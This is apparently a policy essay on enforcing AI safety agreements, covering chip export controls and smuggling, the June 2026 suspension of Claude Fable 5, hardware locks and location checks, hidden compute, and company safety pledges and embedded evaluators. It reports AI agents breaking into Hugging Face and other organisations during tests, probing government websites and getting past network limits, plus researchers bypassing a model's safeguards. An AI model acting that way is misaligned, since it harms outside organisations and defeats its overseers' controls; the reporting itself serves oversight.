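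A chip embargo is also a slow punishment. A country that owns a million AI chips, imports another million a year and makes 200,000 would have 1.2 million after a year under embargo, instead of 2.2 million. But its original chips would still work, so a forbidden training run already under way could finish. A ban on renting computing power takes effect at once, though only against developers that rent.

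### How Washington has used the controls

The US export controls of October 2022 barred sales to China of chips above a set performance limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said they targeted chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. The United States tightened the limit in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

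In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it reversed course. Nvidia had by then reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s. *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2025) connects the reversal to a trade deal under which China had apparently begun to license exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. In December Trump said that China could buy the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent, and the next month BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales. None of these changes was related to how safely Chinese companies were building AI.

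Smugglers have also weakened the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because BIS has few people looking for smuggled chips. According to CNAS, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Some evasion of export controls begins at the factory. In 2024 TechInsights, a private Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the parts for another Chinese customer, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them. Neither TSMC's checks nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had prevented the breach. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation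 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which added procedures to help chip factories and packaging firms comply with the controls.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are barred from buying. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials' suspicions had centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

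On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other places. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk.

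The rule closes several gaps. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing in linked data centres and counts customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows a licence is needed. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Chip sellers and foreign data centres therefore do most of the checking, much as banks do under the FATF's system.

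China can retaliate because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which would have required a Chinese licence even for some foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks it suspended most of this for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and the wider trade truce runs until 10 January. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. An American president using chips to enforce a safety agreement would therefore have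 to consider how Chinese mineral exporters would respond, as presidents already do when they use chips to gain an advantage.

### Controls built for advantage

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that the narrow chip supply chain would let governments monitor and enforce an international ban on superintelligence. Under this plan, the United States would first ban it at home, then agree with other countries to use export controls and sanctions against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it.

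Much of what is needed to use export controls for AI safety already exists. The November rule requires suppliers to find out who uses a large data centre, and BIS will decide licence applications case by case. BIS could grant a licence on condition that the data centre reported large training runs or admitted inspectors, which would not require a new treaty.

But the present rule depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users. For any other kind of AI, a Chinese developer needs a licence however careful it is, while an American developer renting the same chips needs none. The earlier cases of Iraq and Iran showed that a penalty achieves little when the target can't escape it by complying, and this rule sets no safety standard to comply with.

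The controls may still have made the world somewhat safer by slowing the spread of frontier development, which leaves fewer developers to watch. They have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and each advance there weakens future threats to cut off its supply. The United States and China together could probably hold a smaller country to a safety agreement by threatening to withhold chips. The threat is much weaker between the two of them, because China would see an embargo imposed for safety, with some justification, as a continuation of the one it already faces.

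### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter saying it would need a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries Bloomberg's quotations from it.

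Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) matches the letter. It says that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. American customers also lost access, which the order did not require.

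Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same. Anthropic was the company under investigation, but the government published no evidence against its claim.

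On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter granting permission, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and covered their foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

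The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries but applied to foreigners everywhere. People who query a model never receive the model itself, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. One user of the models sued on 23 June. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter", and Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

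Even so, the order worked within hours, whereas the first UN sanctions on Iran took more than four years. A private company detected the problem, and one government department imposed the remedy without asking a court, Congress or an ally. The government paid almost nothing because the cost fell on Anthropic and its customers. No other government could have done this. The EU could have banned Fable 5 in Europe, but Anthropic would have kept serving everyone else.

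The order succeeded because Anthropic is an American company and its customers could reach the models only through servers that the company and its partners controlled. Lutnick could not have recalled a Chinese model, or an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The order also restricted users by nationality, whereas a safety rule would have restricted dangerous uses by anyone. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that their government considered too dangerous for a British hospital.

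The shutdown made foreign governments more wary of depending on American AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes alarm among politicians in several countries. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed steps towards European digital autonomy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that Brussels gained a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty, and that Brussels and Washington need a forum for such disputes. If Europeans build or buy alternatives, the next American order will affect fewer people. They have few good alternatives yet, so Washington's power will probably last for some time.

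American companies may also comply without a formal order. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

### Limits built into the chips

Because a government can change or withdraw its orders, engineers have proposed building some of the enforcement into the hardware, where it would depend less on one government's policy.

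The simplest proposal is a registry that records each AI chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Seven of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. A registry would work only if someone checked that the chips were where their owners claimed.

Scher and Thiergart's location checks could help inspectors confirm where chips are by timing their replies to known servers. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Singapore is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal from a Singaporean server to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy, so inspectors would need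 servers near every large site. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software, but customers choose whether to install it.

Another design makes a chip stop working unless it receives a fresh licence. An authority would issue each licence as a code good for a limited amount of computing, and the chip would check the code's digital signature and count down the remaining allowance as it worked. The authority would punish a breach by not renewing the licence. Enforcement would therefore continue when governments do nothing, which reverses the usual free-rider problem. Trager and colleagues hoped to achieve the same reversal by certifying countries.

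The authority's signing key would then be extremely valuable, and several parties could share it. If the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each held one part, and any three parts were enough to sign a licence, no government could license a chip alone and no two could block a licence. If the United States withdrew, the other four could still keep everyone else's chips running. If a licence needed all five parts, its withdrawal would eventually stop every licensed chip, including those in the United States.

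China would probably reject the three-part version, since the United States and two allies could outvote it. Both countries would want a veto. Either government could then refuse to license a rival's data centre, or take no action against its own unlicensed chips. The keys would mainly be useful for controlling third countries, as with the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty.

Distrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 contained a back door. Nvidia denied it and argued that chips should never have kill switches. The Fable 5 order must have strengthened the suspicion that Washington would use a kill switch. A lock also requires the cooperation of the chip's designer, usually an American company today. If the United States withdrew, Nvidia could leave the lock out of its next chip, though TSMC could refuse to make that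 chip.

### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware enforcement into three tasks for governments: making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that all new chips go to monitored sites, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. They define an *enforcement breaking point* as the amount of computing below which a method stops working. Most proposals focus on monitored chips, but in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, the search for hidden chips fails first.

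When a violation needs fewer chips, monitoring each known chip is no harder, but inspections cost more because there are more sites to cover. As a last resort, someone can cut the power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible as long as only a few factories can make them. However, hidden sites become harder to recognise as they get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd beside a fairly small building. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and their electricity use is similar to that of a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

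These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and about a million may remain unaccounted for after further work. The smuggling estimates suggest that a state could easily fill a hidden site, since 10,000 chips would be only 7 per cent of CNAS's median estimate for a single year.

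The search will stay feasible for less time if the computing needed for a dangerous capability falls quickly. Suppose that capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach it three years from now, with its chips running at half their rated speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in three years | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
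|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 weeks | 13 months | 11 years |
| Threefold | About 4 × 10^24 | 9 days | 12 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Sixfold | About 5 × 10^23 | 1 day | 11 days | 3.5 months |

Today, a site small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to do the job. If the compute required falls threefold each year, then in about 2.3 years a site with 1,000 H100s could do it in six months. This would become possible in about 1.4 years if the requirement falls sixfold each year, and in a little over four years if it falls 1.8-fold.

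*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the rate. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold case lies just outside the range. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

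The average may exaggerate the danger from small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower. But a developer can save much of the original effort by copying an existing model through distillation, which means training on its answers. Newer chips also fit the same computing into a smaller building. A government planning an agreement should probably assume a threefold fall in the computing needed and prepare for a faster one, because it can relax an unnecessary limit more easily than it can find a site it has missed.

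Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a search for hidden chips is needed only once, when an agreement begins, if governments then track every new chip. This makes an early start valuable, but the approach depends on China's cooperation. Their plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but it leaves aside questions of sovereignty, and no foreign supplier can shut a Chinese factory that already has its machines.

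China's output of AI chips is small but large enough to matter. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and in September Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Chinese factories have no EUV machines and too little advanced memory, so their chips are worse and more of them fail. Some Chinese developers still seem to prefer American hardware. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek and three others trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. But even 200,000 Huawei chips would fill 20 sites of 10,000 each. Foreign governments can slow the growth of that supply by withholding machines and memory, but an agreement that covered all of it would need inspectors inside Chinese factories, which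 would require the Chinese government's consent.

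## Safety promises made by AI companies

A few companies openly own the largest known clusters of AI chips. Most of them have voluntarily promised to test their models, protect them from theft and hold back the most dangerous ones. If outsiders could rely on those promises, governments would have much less to enforce. Breaking such a promise is rarely an offence in itself, but the company may lose staff, investors, customers or political goodwill.

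### What a broken promise costs

AI developers have to care what their researchers think, because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. Researchers can also see broken promises that outsiders can't. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Within a year, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received its promised share. OpenAI lost some respected researchers but kept growing.

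In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to air his fears about AI. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* says his post set off the wave of warnings that preceded chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development. But many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value if their company slows down, and managers can ignore those who complain. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

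Investors mostly want growth, so a company that slows down for safety may find it harder to raise money. A stock-market listing adds legal pressure, because American investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic has filed for a listing, and Duball notes that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Large customers can ask for safety audits, as the section on blacklists described, but few individual users choose a chatbot based on its maker's safety policy.

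Consumer-protection law can make a voluntary promise more like a legal duty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose public statements deceive its customers. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about the privacy of their data. It paid no fine but had to accept an order about its future conduct, and it paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking that order. However, the law punishes false statements, not changes in policy, so a company can usually announce a weaker policy and then follow it. The law also encourages vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

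Some companies make safety promises to avoid regulation, and these promises should last about as long as the threat of regulation does. That threat was fairly strong in 2023. According to Duball, President Trump still opposed federal legislation by late September 2026, and Congress was at an impasse.

### How well companies have kept their pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the text. The companies promised to test their models by having people try to make them misbehave, to share information about risks, and to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish their models' limitations, study risks to society,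 apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The original group included China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung as well as the main American developers, and a few more companies joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, made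 a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 phrases quoted from the 2023 commitments, including one about advancing AI safety research. A company got a point for each phrase if the researchers found public documents showing it had done what the phrase required. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, grades companies on a broader range of conduct in its AI Safety Index.

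| Study | What it scored | Best result | Overall result | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | 16 companies on 30 phrases | OpenAI, 83% | Average of 53% | Security of model weights, 17% |
| Stelling and colleagues (2025) | 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria | Anthropic, 35% | 8% to 35% | Numerical limits on risk, and thresholds for pausing |
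| AI Safety Index (December 2025) | 8 companies on 35 indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ | C+ to D− | Plans for controlling superintelligence, with no grade above D |

In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI scored 33 per cent, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or D−.

The score for protecting model weights is hard to interpret. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero, but a company that protects its models well has good reason not to describe how, so the score partly reflects how much companies disclose. A foreign government, however, can't distinguish a promise kept in secret from a broken one. The method is also generous in one respect, because a single document can earn the point however little the company did. Stelling and colleagues asked for much more detail, which may explain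 most of the difference between their top score of 35 and the top score of 83 here.

Most companies met the easy part of the Seoul commitments by publishing a safety framework. But they generally didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so outsiders could hardly tell when a company had broken its promise to stop. Companies face no penalty for breaking even the clearer commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, Google replied that it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further.

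### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic had made one of the firmest promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

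Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company argued that if the more careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place, and that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023.

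Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its analysis of the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, thought the change showed that methods of assessing risk weren't keeping up with the technology. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

One company's pause would not have stopped frontier AI from advancing. But the new promise lapses when competition is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The original policy may also have influenced rivals and legislators partly because it was unconditional.

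The length of a pause strongly affects how far a developer falls behind. If the best models double in some ability every four months, a developer that stops for two weeks ends up about 8 per cent behind where it would have been, while one that stops for six months ends up about 65 per cent behind. A promise to stop until a hard scientific problem is solved sets no limit on how far behind the developer could fall. OpenAI had already allowed for this in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These clauses resemble the reciprocity between states described earlier, except that each company judges its rivals' conduct for itself, without inspectors.

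### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

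| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same attack, and concern about a new model's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
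| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training got past network limits | No end date given |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that both companies largely restarted training after strengthening their internal safeguards. It isn't clear exactly when the pause ended. OpenAI also decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably cost it more than a short break in training.

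These pauses show that competition doesn't always stop a company from pausing. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause because of a danger nobody had yet seen. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real business, which exposed the company to lawsuits and alarmed its customers, so it had commercial reasons to fix the problem before training more agents. The two companies were also dealing with similar incidents in the same weeks, and neither had much chance to get ahead while the other paused. Each company decided for itself what counted as a pause and when it was safe to resume, and outsiders learned about the pauses mostly from the companies' own announcements.

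### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 pledges.

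The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the Accord's text. The Accord contains four "layers of controls and audits" and a promise to hold joint meetings. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, the task force met the signatories and announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

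| Clause | What it asks for | What it leaves open | Steps announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking | How to measure either, and what makes a control "robust" | Announce a process by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's power to stop a project | Form it by 31 December |
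| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they can see and whether they publish | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and make sure that problems are fixed | How soon, and who hears about a failure | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January |
| Joint meetings | Set standards and best practices | Any deadline | None |

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company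 had broken them. "Will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly. By law, CFIUS agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and Martin thinks the Accord leaves others to create those conditions. (The committee's own agreements have some force: in 2024 it disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking one.)

Martin is right that the Accord creates no legal duty, but its closing lines are firmer than the passage he criticises. They state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. A company that had hired no auditor a year later would find it hard to deny breaking its word, and a customer or investor who had relied on the statement might have a claim for deception. The December deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is poor, so a company could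 meet every deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, criticizes it for leaving developers free to define the scope of their own oversight. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another, but the text doesn't give them access to each other's models or a way to act on what they find.

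The psychologist Gary Marcus observed that the Accord doesn't mention slowing down, which several of its signatories had favoured two weeks earlier. Martin attributes the omission to commercial incentives. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and moving money and computing power from better models to safer ones makes business sense only if safety earns as much. The Accord doesn't change how much either earns.

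*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the pact with the 2023 pledges, which it closely resembles. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known the pledges wouldn't be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. One of Trump's own orders lets companies give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, but this is also voluntary, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*.

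### Evaluators inside the companies

Sanger thinks the Accord goes further than the 2023 pledges because the companies agreed to embed outside experts. But the text requires only an external "auditor or evaluator", so an accounting firm that visited once a year might qualify. Amodei made a stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He called for independent evaluators inside frontier companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and then international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that "Dario is right".

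Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

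OpenAI's version is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where an assessment needs them.

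Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several researchers say the access OpenAI has given assessors falls short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees who most need to talk. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

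Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI cited only the Accord when announcing the programme. The weaker collective promise may have given the company a respectable way to retreat from its stronger individual one. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful protection because readers may then learn if OpenAI refuses to let Apollo see something important.

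Evaluators embedded in AI companies could make broken safety promises much easier to detect, but they can punish a company only by embarrassing it. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. A bank can't send its inspectors away, and its regulator can fine it or shut it down, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report.

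### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei's second proposal, coordination between companies, faces a legal obstacle. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking about its motives. Arguing that the deal improves safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial.

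Under antitrust law, an agreement between AI companies to share test methods, report incidents or follow a common safety standard is much less risky than an agreement to pause training, because courts would normally weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A pact among six companies not to train larger models until the summer would look a lot like a limit on output. A company can always pause independently, but even a public offer to pause if a rival does may be risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, for using a call with investors to signal the terms on which it would end a price war.

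Amodei therefore wants the government to waive these restrictions. Anthropic, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The Council on Foreign Relations article refers to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already holding talks on safety. Martin suggests that Trump's signature on the Accord could signal that federal enforcers would not act against such coordination. That signal would give the companies little protection, because state governments and private parties can also sue. They have four years to do so, which is long enough to outlast the administration, and private claimants can win three times their losses.

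The Defense Production Act of 1950 may already offer a more secure route. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, a term the Act defines broadly, and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover an agreement to slow AI training. Using it would also put the administration in charge of the agreement, so the companies' promise would again depend on the US government.

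### What stood behind self-regulation in older industries

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company is embarrassed in front of peers. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The government was tightening its own rules at the same time, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

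Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked because operators knew another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They also had reason to listen because insurers took INPO's grades into account and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. The owner's top executives left the following year, after INPO had also written to the board.

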